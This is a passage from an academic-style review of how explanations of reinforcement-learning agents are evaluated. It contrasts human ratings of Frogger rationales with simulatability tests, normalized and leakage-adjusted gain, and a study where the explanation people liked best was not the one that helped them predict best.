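To explain why they asked about impressions, Ehsan and colleagues argued in 2017 that explanations build rapport and confidence between people and machines, and that an agent that communicates like a human may make people more satisfied and more willing to use it. In 2019 they added that people's perceptions affect their trust in a system, and that people won't adopt a system they don't trust, however well it works.

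They took their four statements partly from research on why people accept new technology. In the best-known theory in that field, the Technology Acceptance Model, acceptance depends on how useful and how easy to use people expect a product to be. The confidence statement adapts a related idea, how well people expect the system to perform. They meant the understandability statement to indicate perceived ease of use. On that reading, a high score means that the rationale was easy to take in, but doesn't necessarily mean that it gave the reader a correct picture of the agent.

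They also had no established alternative to ratings. In their 2018 paper, they point out that explanations are hard to evaluate because whether one is appropriate is subjective. The paper was about characters in computer games, such as a computer-controlled teammate whose odd behaviour frustrates the player. Ratings are a good measure for this use, because if a teammate's explanations seem believable and make the game more enjoyable, they achieve most of what the designer wanted, whether or not they are true.

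The argument is weaker for search-and-rescue robots, which the 2017 paper also discusses. If an explanation raised people's confidence in such a robot even when the robot was wrong, the team would be less safe, even though people liked the robot more. Evidence that people accept an agent is reassuring only if their acceptance depends on how well the agent performs, which the Frogger studies did not examine. The studies also measured what people said about the robots after a single session. Ehsan and colleagues warned that the novelty of a talking agent may have affected the results, and that their averages gave a mistake at a critical moment the same weight as any other.

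Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, accept that ratings are useful for finding out what people prefer. But they object when researchers call an explanation successful because it was rated highly, without testing whether it served its purpose for its intended users. They add that ratings may depend on who the raters are and how the questions are worded, which makes results hard to reproduce.

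### Ratings after Frogger

Many later researchers built explanations from the agent's own workings, which the Frogger generators had not used, but still tested the explanations by asking people what they thought of them. Gyevnar and Towers were describing this lasting habit.

*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) describes HEX-RL, an agent that plays text adventures such as *Zork*. The agent keeps a network of facts about the game world, and its explanations list the facts that received the most attention when it chose an action. When it opens a bottle, for example, part of its explanation is "I have bottle. Bottle is interactable." Forty crowd workers compared these explanations with ones that a simpler method had copied from the game's text. For the bottle, the simpler method picked out a sentence about a brown sack that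 smelled of hot peppers. The workers answered questions adapted from the Frogger study, and they preferred HEX-RL's explanations on confidence, human-likeness and understandability.

The link to the agent's attention is HEX-RL's main advance over Frogger, but the workers in this test could not give it credit for that. They saw only the situation, the action and the two explanations, so an invented fact that suited the scene would have looked just as good. Their answers to the three questions were also too closely related to count as three separate pieces of evidence. Human-likeness and understandability had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and the other two pairs had correlations of 0.67 and 0.70. The workers may have been giving much the same overall opinion each time.

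In another test, Peng and colleagues asked people how much they agreed that they could get the same score as the agent by following an explanation. The researchers recorded only this agreement, though they could have checked people's performance by letting them play.

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, explained the actions of simulated cars on a highway. Their method identifies the causes of an action by changing parts of the situation, or of the car's goals and expectations, and checking whether the action changes. They showed 189 people three short clips and asked them to rank seven explanations of each action, four from their method and three from older methods based on rules of thumb.

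People preferred the causal version of each type of explanation to its older counterpart. For one lane change, the older explanation was that the car had been in the left lane. The causal one added that the car was two seconds from a collision and that the right lane was empty. It was both more complete and better founded, so the ranking doesn't show which quality led people to prefer it. The subject of the explanation also mattered. An older method that described the traffic situation ranked above two of the causal explanations, those about the car's rewards and the likely results of its actions.

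Nashed and colleagues call a user study the gold standard for judging explanations, but in theirs they asked participants only for preferences. They could also have used the causal explanations to test prediction. Someone who has read that the car changed lanes partly because the right lane was empty should be able to say what it might do if that lane were full.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026), the most recent of these studies, comes closest to separating the explanations people like from the ones that work. It studied programs that act on explicit beliefs, goals and plans, so software can read the reasons for an action directly from the plan. A full explanation lists all of these reasons, while a contrastive explanation lists only those that explain why the agent did one thing instead of another. For example, when a pancake robot mixes the batter by hand, the full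 explanation includes its goal of making pancakes, but the contrastive one is only that it has no mixer.

Winikoff received 161 responses to an online questionnaire and analysed 104. Each person read about three situations involving the pancake robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations side by side. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. In one of the situations where they preferred the full explanation, the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula. Its contrastive explanation was "because I have a spatula", which leaves out that the first side was done.

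Yet people who read only full explanations and people who read only contrastive ones did not rate the explanations' quality significantly differently in any of the six situations. This may be partly because differences between separate groups are harder to detect. It also resembles the Frogger ratings, where an explanation's score depended on the others shown with it. Participants' answers were also not very stable. Winikoff excluded 27 of the 131 people who had passed the attention checks because their answers to a short and a long set of questions about trust in the same system differed by at least 2 points out of 10.

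Winikoff measured effectiveness by trust, self-assessed understanding and belief that the system had acted correctly. Contrastive explanations did better than full ones on trust for both systems, on understanding in one of six situations, and on belief in correctness in two. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two situations, people who read full explanations were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

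Winikoff treats higher trust as a benefit because the systems in the study were trustworthy. But people could have reported more trust without being better able to predict what the robot would do next. The study also doesn't show whether a short, confident reason would have raised trust just as much in a robot that was making a mistake.

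## How can a person's ability to predict an agent be measured?

To test prediction, a rating study like those on Frogger would need to add only new situations, a list of actions the agent could take, and a record of what it did. Researchers could then mark each prediction right or wrong.

Simulatability is how accurately an observer can predict what a model or agent does. The observer is usually a person but can be another model. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers mostly judged whether people could understand a model by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They described two tests of simulatability. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts what the model will output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the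 output and says what would need to change for the model to give a different one.

### Four kinds of test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran forward simulation with university students. The students had to predict two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test had four stages:

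1. The student studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. The student predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The student studied the original 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. The student predicted the same new inputs again.

Students had to predict the model's behavior on inputs that none of the explanations covered, so they had to work out something general about the model. They couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned.

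The same test works for agents. In *RACCER* (2023), people studied 10 of a game-playing agent's moves and then, without any explanations, predicted its action in 10 situations. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues had 120 people watch agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and tested whether explanations helped them predict the agents' actions. Gyevnar and Towers point out that such tests are easy to run but may reveal little about an agent that takes thousands of actions to reach its goal. Someone can guess many single moves without knowing what the agent is trying to do.

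Hase and Bansal changed the original counterfactual simulation task because asking people to invent changes is hard at scale. Their students saw an input, the model's output and a slightly altered input, then predicted the output for the altered one. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original output. The frog that always hops right in column two would suit this test, because the true reason and the plausible one lead to different predictions when the car is removed.

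*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that takes the long way round a wall to avoid some stairs. A reader can work out that blocking off the stairs might change the route if the explanation mentions them, but not if it gives only the higher expected utility, as the Frogger agent's Q-values do.

Goal identification covers a longer stretch of behaviour. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* tested people with four agents trained to play Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats dots and avoids ghosts. The researchers rewarded one agent for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. Participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent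 had. The researchers knew the right answer because they had set the rewards. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The choice of goals can make this test too easy. One type of explanation listed the rewards the agent expected, and only the agent that tried to lose a life received negative ones. People identified that goal 50.5% of the time, which they could have done just by noticing a minus sign, but they did little better than chance on the other three.

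In the fourth kind of test, people do a job that should be easier if they understand the agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a study that randomly assigned 37 people to get explanations and 33 to get none. Everyone tried to identify why an agent that gathers ingredients and completes recipes had failed. Such tasks are close to what people want explanations for, but people may do well for other reasons. A strong chess player who solves puzzles with an AI assistant might have solved them without its explanations.

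### From accuracy to gain

An observer who predicts 70% of an agent's moves after reading explanations might have predicted nearly as many without them. Researchers therefore measure accuracy under both conditions and subtract. The result is the simulatability gain:

$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

This gain can't be large if people already predict the agent well. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide it by the largest gain that was possible, which gives the normalized simulatability gain:

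$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Some invented results show the difference:

| Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 10 points | 0.25 |
| 90% | 92.5% | 2.5 points | 0.25 |
| 90% | 85% | −5 points | −0.50 |

The explanations removed a quarter of the observer's errors in each of the first two rows, although the plain gain was four times as large in the first row as in the second. In the third row, the explanations misled the observer and increased the errors by half.

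Mayne and colleagues warn that the normalized gain is unstable when the observer starts with little room for improvement. In a test of 100 questions, one extra correct answer raises it by 0.025 if the observer started at 60%, but by 0.1 if the observer started at 90%. An observer also cannot reach a score of 1 if the agent sometimes acts at random. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest reachable score for two language models by running them repeatedly and scoring an imaginary observer who always predicted each model's most common answer.

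Both versions of the gain are averages, so they can hide cases where explanations made correct predictions wrong. A rise from 60 to 70 correct predictions could mean the explanations corrected 10 and spoiled none, or corrected 25 and spoiled 15. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) counts the two kinds of change separately for this reason.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, let observers decline to answer and use another score, called precision, which is the share of the inferences people do make that match the model's answers. Someone who reads a model's explanation that "all birds can fly" will infer that the model will say penguins can fly, but can't infer whether it will say penguins can swim. Precision excludes blind guesses, but an explanation that applies to very few cases could still score well on them. Chen and colleagues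 therefore also measure generality, which is how varied those cases are. Hase and Bansal dealt with the same problem by requiring a prediction every time. Precision also isn't compared with how well people predict without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations added.

### When the explanation contains the answer

An observer who reads "I moved right to avoid the car" before predicting that same move has been given the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage and don't consider it a fault in an explanation. They estimate that human-written explanations gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one set of questions and 97% in another. But if researchers count only correct predictions, a generator can get a perfect score by stating the move without giving a reason.

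Their solution is to have the observer make three predictions: one from the situation alone, one from the situation and the explanation, and one from the explanation alone. If the last is correct, the explanation counts as leaking. They then work out the average gain for leaking and non-leaking explanations separately and give the two groups equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1), \qquad \text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, \hat e_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\big)$$

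LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. The label kᵢ is 1 if explanation i leaks and 0 if it doesn't, and n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups. The first term in the sum is 1 if the observer correctly predicts the output ŷᵢ from the situation xᵢ and the explanation êᵢ, and 0 otherwise. The second does the same for the situation alone. Here is an invented example with 100 explanations:

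| | Explanations | Correct without | Correct with | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 80 | 0.40 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 11 | −0.05 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 91 | 0.31 |

Nearly all of the plain gain of 0.31 comes from explanations that contain the answer. The adjusted score is (0.40 − 0.05)/2 = 0.175.

*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that the adjustment may not work when leakage is very common. If 97 explanations in 100 leak, the other three determine half of the score. Luck also affects which explanations count as leaking. With only two possible answers, an observer who learns nothing from an explanation will still guess correctly half the time, and the explanation will count as leaking whenever they do.

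It is simpler to ask about a situation that the explanation doesn't describe, as Hase and Bansal did. But Gyevnar and Towers note that some explanations already include what would have changed the agent's action, as in "If the car had not been there, I would have gone up", so they contain the answer to the obvious counterfactual question.

### Predicting the agent instead of the right answer

Hase and Bansal's film-review model was correct about 81% of the time, so a person who ignored the model and judged every review correctly would have predicted about 81% of its outputs. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which would lower that person's score to 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the alterations changed the model's output, so always predicting no change would also have scored 50%. Because of this balancing, the scores don't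 show how often people would correctly predict the model's output in ordinary use, where it makes fewer mistakes.

A similar problem arises in games, although most moves have no official right answer. If a Frogger agent usually plays sensibly, anyone who knows the game can predict many of its moves by choosing sensible ones. Explanations could also raise people's accuracy just by teaching them the game.

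Clear instructions help participants predict the agent's answer instead of giving their own. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) called the language model a "robot" and told participants to predict the robot's answer. Those predictions then have to be scored against the model's answer, even when it is wrong. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) uses a variant that gives credit for predicting the correct answer, because adding noise to the model had made its outputs too erratic to predict. A high score on this variant shows that an explanation points to the correct answer, which may not be the answer the model gave.

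### Choosing the new situations

Explanations can't add much when people can already predict what the agent will do. If the only change to the Frogger board is a log on the far side of the river, most people will correctly predict that the frog does the same thing again. In Hong and Roth's human study, participants correctly predicted 82% of answers without explanations when only a word such as "all" or "some" changed in the question.

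If a new situation differs too much from the one explained, predicting the agent's behavior requires knowledge that the explanation can't supply. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen and colleagues' work, in which a model compares weights to conclude that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. The observer must then predict the model's answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The same reasoning applies, but the observer also needs to know the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

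Altered situations can also be unnatural. Hase and Bansal's program turned a review that called a film "rich with human events" into one that called it "vibrant with devoid events". They defended using such inputs because the model will still respond to them, and they wanted to cover everything it might do. That argument suits an engineer looking for bugs, but it is weaker if the aim is to find out whether people can predict the model on the reviews it will actually be given.

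Mayne and colleagues paired real records instead of inventing altered ones. Two patients could form a pair, for example, if their descriptions differed in at most two features. They allowed two differences because changing one feature at a time can miss how features interact. Researchers could do something similar for a game by searching recorded play for pairs of boards that differ by one or two cars.

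### Getting better with practice

In Hase and Bansal's test, the round with explanations always came second, after the students had studied the examples twice and attempted every question once. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but some of it could have come from practice. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes a driving study with the same weakness. People watched short videos of a car and predicted its next actions, then predicted the same actions again with explanations.

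Reversing the order doesn't solve the problem, because people can't forget an explanation they have read. Having a second group do both rounds without explanations would show how much of the improvement comes from practice. If that group's accuracy rose from 60% to 66% while the accuracy of the group with explanations rose from 60% to 70%, the explanations would account for four of the ten points.

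Researchers can also assign each person to only one condition. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) divided participants into four groups and asked them all to predict a game-playing agent's choice at each decision point. The control group saw only the agent's actions, their consequences and the score. The other groups also saw a map of the parts of the screen that mattered to the agent, a chart of the rewards it expected from each action, or both. This design prevents the order of conditions from affecting the results, but it needs more participants because some people are better at prediction than others.

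### Language models as observers

Testing people is slow. Hase and colleagues made 1,800 predictions by hand to check their automatic scores on 600 examples, less than 1% of their data. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five observers making each prediction both with and without an explanation. This required 1.26 million predictions, so they used language models as the observers. *ConSim* (2025) also uses model observers because of scale, but treats their results as an approximation that can justify a later study with people.

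To test whether an explanation contains information that predicts the agent, researchers can use any observer that can extract that information. Mayne and colleagues use their scores in roughly this way, as evidence of faithfulness. But a model can substitute for people in testing whether an explanation helps them only if it responds to explanations as they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend that researchers validate such substitutes in experiments with people before relying on them.

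A model used in place of people has to gain and lose accuracy on the same explanations as they do, as well as match their average accuracy. Suppose people and a model both gain 10 points overall, but people gain them from short explanations and the model from long ones. A researcher who used the model to choose between short and long explanations would choose the wrong length. The model also needs to start with a similar ability to predict the agent, since an observer who already predicts well has little to gain.

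Hase and colleagues found that an individual explanation's effect on their model observer correlated only moderately (0.29) with its effect on the researchers themselves. Chen and colleagues compare the agreement between a model and a person with the agreement between two people, which is a fair standard because people also disagree about what an explanation implies.

More generally, studies that replace human participants with language models have had mixed results. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a study of explanations with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions, although some models matched people better than others. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), GPT-4o failed to reproduce people's biases and introduced its own, which led to different findings.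 *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models can't stand in for people in situations too far from their training data.

People's biases affect how well they predict agents. In one part of the Ms. Pac-Man study, each of the four goals was correct 100 times, but participants chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" only 86 times. The researchers suspect people preferred to believe the agent was trying to stay alive. A model without this bias might predict the agent better and still be a poor substitute for a person. Mayne and colleagues used several models, which reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but the models may all differ from people in the same way.

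### Designing a sound study

A sound study of the Frogger explanations would randomly assign people to watch the frog's moves with or without the explanations. Both groups would then predict the frog's moves on boards they hadn't seen. A third group could read explanations that belonged to different moves, to check whether the content mattered or whether having something to read just made people pay more attention.

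The boards would need to include many cases where the agent makes a mistake or acts unlike a human player. The life-losing Ms. Pac-Man agent served this purpose in the goal-identification study. Researchers should report results on these cases separately. If explanations improved predictions by 10 points on sensible moves and worsened them by 10 points on an equal number of strange ones, an overall gain of zero would hide both effects.

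Participants should also say how sure they are of each prediction. In Hong and Roth's study with people, explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. If the researchers had recorded accuracy alone, the explanations would have seemed slightly helpful. But a person who is confident in a wrong prediction may be less likely to keep watching a robot than one who is unsure.

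## Can an explanation that ignores how the agent decides still help people predict it?

The Frogger generators use only the board and the frog's move, so an ideal observer who saw both would learn nothing more about the agent's policy from the explanation. Real observers overlook much of what they could infer from a move, so an explanation may still help them predict the agent. It may also mislead them, depending on how closely the agent resembles the people whose explanations the generator learned from.

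### Why the explanation adds no information

If two agents with different policies make the same move on the same board, they get the same explanation, because the generator doesn't change after training. Even if its wording is partly random, any given explanation is as likely for one agent as for the other. The explanation therefore can't help someone who has seen the board and the move work out which agent they are watching.

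This is a case of the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. The theorem uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. Let Π be the agent's policy, S the state, A the action and E the explanation. If the generator produces E from S and A alone, then:

$$I(\Pi; E) \le I(\Pi; S, A) = I(\Pi; S, A, E)$$

The inequality means that the explanation contains no more information about the policy than the observed move does. The equality means that the explanation adds no information about the policy for someone who already knows the move.

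This is also true of long explanations. Those from the complete-view generator mention approaching logs and later jumps, but the generator derives these details from a board that the observer can also see. Reading many explanations doesn't help either, because a hundred explanations add no information to the hundred moves they describe.

The argument assumes that the observer saw everything the generator received. A passenger who was looking at a phone when a self-driving car braked would learn something from being told that a child had run into the road. In the Frogger studies, however, people watched each move on video.

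### Why it might help anyway

In 2017, Ehsan and colleagues wrote that their rationalizations "must still give some amount of insight into what the agent is doing". The theorem allows this because it covers everything an observer could possibly work out from a move, and people work out much less. They may overlook a car or not realize that a log is about to drift out of reach, and an explanation can point to the object that probably mattered. Similarly, a list of a large number's prime factors adds no information to the number itself, but it is useful to anyone who can't find the factors.

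The theorem also assumes that the observer knows how common each policy is, which someone new to Frogger doesn't. The generators learned from players what people tend to have in mind on boards like this one, and their explanations can convey some of that knowledge. But it is knowledge about players in general, so it helps people predict an agent only if the agent moves for similar reasons.

The 2017 paper gives some reason to doubt that. It describes Frogger as a notable test because reinforcement learning does not "learn to play Frogger like human players". If the agent only learns differently, it may still respond to cars and logs much as a person would once it is trained. But if it also plays differently, human players' reasons will be a poor guide to its next move.

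### Two agents with the same explanation

In an invented example, one kind of agent plays like a person, moving right when a car is ahead and otherwise moving up. Another kind always moves right. An observer sees an agent move right with a car ahead, and the generator's explanation is "I moved right to avoid the car". The observer must then predict the same agent's moves on new boards, half of which have a car ahead.

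Suppose that an observer who hasn't read the explanation expects the agent to move right every time. This is correct on all the boards if the agent always moves right, but on only half of them if the agent is human-like. An observer who believes the explanation expects a move to the right only when a car is ahead. This is correct on all the boards for the human-like agent and on half of them for the other. If a share p of agents is human-like, the average accuracies are:

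$$\text{Acc}_{\text{without}} = (1-p) + 0.5p = 1 - 0.5p$$

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} = p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.5p$$

The simulatability gain is therefore p − 0.5.

| Share of human-like agents (p) | Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 90% | +30 points |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 60% | −30 points |

The explanation cuts the observer's errors by three quarters when most agents are human-like, but quadruples them when most are not. Raters who saw only the original move would see the same board, move and explanation in both cases, so they would rate the explanation no lower when it increases errors.

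This is consistent with the theorem. When no car is ahead, an ideal observer who knew p would expect the agent to move up if p were 0.8 and right if p were 0.2. They would be correct 90% of the time in both cases without reading the explanation. The explanation helps an ordinary observer by correcting a bad assumption, but makes their predictions worse if it replaces a good one.

The choice of boards affects the size of the gain but not its sign. If only a tenth of the boards had no car ahead, the explanation would add 6 points at p = 0.8, because the two kinds of agent behave identically on the other boards.

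The observer could test whether the agent moves right because of a car ahead by watching it on one board with no car ahead. But if it moved right there too, a generator that had learned from people would probably give another sensible reason, such as wanting to be nearer the centre of the board. A reader who accepts a new reason for each move might never notice that the agent always moves right.

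### How well people explain their own choices

Ehsan and colleagues defended rationales partly by comparing them with the reasons people give for their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people arrive at these reasons by judging what would plausibly have caused the behaviour. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. In another, people judged a job applicant and said what had influenced them. Their reports closely matched the real influences on how intelligent they thought she was (a correlation of 0.94), but not those on how much they liked her (−0.31). Outsiders who knew only a summary of the possible influences were about as accurate. On this account, people give correct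 reasons when the real cause happens to be plausible, which is also when a Frogger rationale would be correct.

Newer evidence suggests that people know more about their own choices than that. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to choose between homes or films and to report how much each feature had counted. They compared these reports with weights calculated from the choices and found average correlations between 0.57 and 0.86. People were also more accurate about their own choices than observers who had seen all of those choices. The Frogger generator has less information than those observers because it works from only a single move. Comparing its rationales with human self-explanations therefore makes the rationales look better than they are.

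### Generators that the argument does not cover

Developers can get information about an agent's policy into its explanations by training the generator on that particular agent's decisions, so that the generator's parameters depend on the policy, or by giving the generator access to the agent's internals. A generator trained on enough of the right-moving agent's decisions could learn that cars made no difference. One with access to the whole Q-table could look up the same board without the car and find that moving right still had the highest value.

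These generators can give an observer new information, but they won't necessarily do so. Suppose the Frogger generator had also received an agent's Q-values as input but had still been trained on the players' explanations. The players were explaining their own moves and knew nothing about those Q-values. Training wouldn't have encouraged the generator to use them, because they wouldn't have helped it predict the players' words any better than the board and the move did.

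Training on the agent's decisions has a different weakness, because the generator could fit every decision and still learn the wrong reason. If a car happened to be ahead on every board in the training data, the right-moving agent and the human-like one would have made the same moves.

### Trust in explanations with no content

A reason can change people's behaviour even if it contains no information. In a well-known social psychology experiment, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copy machine. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies".

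In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect with a mock-up diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group of ten saw no explanations, another saw real ones about calories and nutritional values, and the third saw placebic ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

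| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood how the app processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The first row matters most for rating studies, because people felt that they understood the app after reading explanations that contained nothing about how it worked. But the groups were very small, and Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests. The placebic explanations also weren't entirely empty. One included the promise that the recommended meal would give "the best result", which is a reason to choose it even without understanding the algorithm. The experiment is therefore better evidence about perceived understanding than about meal choice.

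Other experiments show that a plausible explanation doesn't always persuade people to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI. Some participants read bogus explanations, which were plausible but not faithful. Fewer of them followed the AI than in the group without explanations, and participants generally favoured their own intuitions.

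Truthful explanations can also give people a false impression. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A frog that truthfully explained its moves by citing its column number might likewise seem a worse player than it is.

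A Frogger rationale has more content than a placebic explanation because it usually describes the board correctly. But like a placebic explanation, it adds no information about the policy. In the invented example with p = 0.2, an observer could feel that they understood the agent and trust it more, while predicting it less accurately than before.

### Explainability pitfalls

The Frogger researchers did not intend to mislead anyone. *Explainability Pitfalls* uses the term "pitfall" for this kind of harm, meaning a harmful effect of an explanation, such as misplaced trust, that its designers neither intended nor foresaw. Dark patterns, by contrast, trick people on purpose, although someone who knows about a pitfall can exploit it, turning it into a dark pattern. Designers may discover a pitfall only after people have used the explanations.

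*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison of three robots with 96 students on an AI course and 53 crowd workers with no background in AI. The students found the robot that displayed unlabelled Q-values harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. Many expected the numbers to be useful later for fixing the robot or predicting its actions. One student thought this robot seemed to know what it was doing, but admitted that they "did not know what it was going to do in the future".

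The students ranked the rationales above plain announcements on all five questions, including confidence and understandability, while the crowd workers significantly preferred them only for friendliness. Several workers liked the announcements because they confirmed that the robot was doing what it said it would. People who build AI systems are more likely to resemble the students, so they may overestimate how much a rationale helps everyone else.

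The rationales were readable but contained no information beyond the move. The Q-values contained more because they came directly from the policy, but most people couldn't use that information. Only a few students worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number.

*Explainability Pitfalls* recommends designs that make people stop and think, for instance by asking them what-if questions. The answer to "What if there had been no car?" would show that the car doesn't affect the agent that always moves right. The Frogger generator couldn't answer that question, because it can only explain moves already made. Developers could get the true answer by deleting the car from a copy of the board and letting the agent choose again.

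## Do the explanations people like best help them predict best?

Answering this question requires ratings and predictions from the same people, which none of the Frogger studies collected. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) collected both from 231 crowd workers who watched a simulated self-driving car. The workers rated plain text as more useful than a decision tree, but they predicted the car better with the tree. Some other studies have found a similar mismatch, while in others people did best with the explanations they liked best.

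### One policy in four formats

The car drove on a three-lane highway and followed a policy in the form of a decision tree. Each worker received this policy in one of four formats:

- Tree: a diagram of the tests and the actions they lead to.
- Basic text: a description that a template produced from the tree.
- Modified text: the same description in simpler language, with indentation.
- Program: if-else statements in pseudo-code.

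These explanations cover the whole policy, whereas a Frogger rationale covers one move. All four came from the same tree, so any difference in how well people predicted should be due mostly to the format.

Each worker first watched a one-minute video in which the car either crashed at the end or reached a finish line. The worker then watched four eight-second clips, chose the car's next actions from five options, and said how confident they were in each choice. In the second round, they made the same four predictions with the explanation. They then completed a survey on usefulness, ease of use, attitude, trust and intention to use. Practice may have improved second-round predictions, but it would have done so in all four groups, so the formats can still be compared.

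Tambwekar and Gombolay combined accuracy and confidence in one score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

Here δ is +1 if prediction i was right and −1 if it was wrong, and c is the worker's confidence, from 0.2 for "not confident" to 1 for "extremely confident". The subscript a means after the explanation and b means before it. The paper's own description mixes up these labels, but the formula measures improvement only if they are read this way. The score can run from −8 to 8. Some invented answers show what a single question can add:

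| Before | After | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, slightly confident (−0.4) | Right, very confident (+0.8) | +1.2 |
| Right, slightly confident (+0.4) | Right, extremely confident (+1.0) | +0.6 |
| Wrong, extremely confident (−1.0) | Wrong, not confident (−0.2) | +0.8 |

The worker in the third row still predicted wrongly but gained more than the worker in the second, because the score rewards losing confidence in a wrong answer. This is reasonable for a car, where misplaced confidence is dangerous. But the score can rise without more correct predictions, so the number of correct answers in the second round is a useful check.

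The tree did well on both measures. Workers with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than those with the modified text, and about 1.1 more than those with the basic text, according to the regression estimates. On the weighted score, the tree scored 2.5 points higher than the modified text, and the program scored 1.4 points higher than the modified text.

The ratings only partly conflicted with the prediction scores. Workers rated the modified text as significantly more useful than either the tree or the program. They found the program harder to use than the other three formats, but did not rate the tree significantly worse than the text on ease of use. Trust did not differ significantly between any of the formats. For the tree, then, only one of the five scales, usefulness, conflicted with the prediction scores. On that scale, workers rated whether the explainable agent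 would improve their effectiveness and performance, so of the five it should have followed the prediction scores most closely.

Workers also had a better attitude to the explainable agent if the first video showed the car reaching the finish line than if it showed a crash. The same policy had produced both videos, so workers were apparently partly rating the driving. The ending made no significant difference to how well they predicted what the agent would do.

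Tambwekar and Gombolay's study took 18 minutes on average, and they caution that people might come to like a format with more practice. They also doubt that watching a simulation made workers feel what was at stake in trusting a self-driving car.

### What the reader brings

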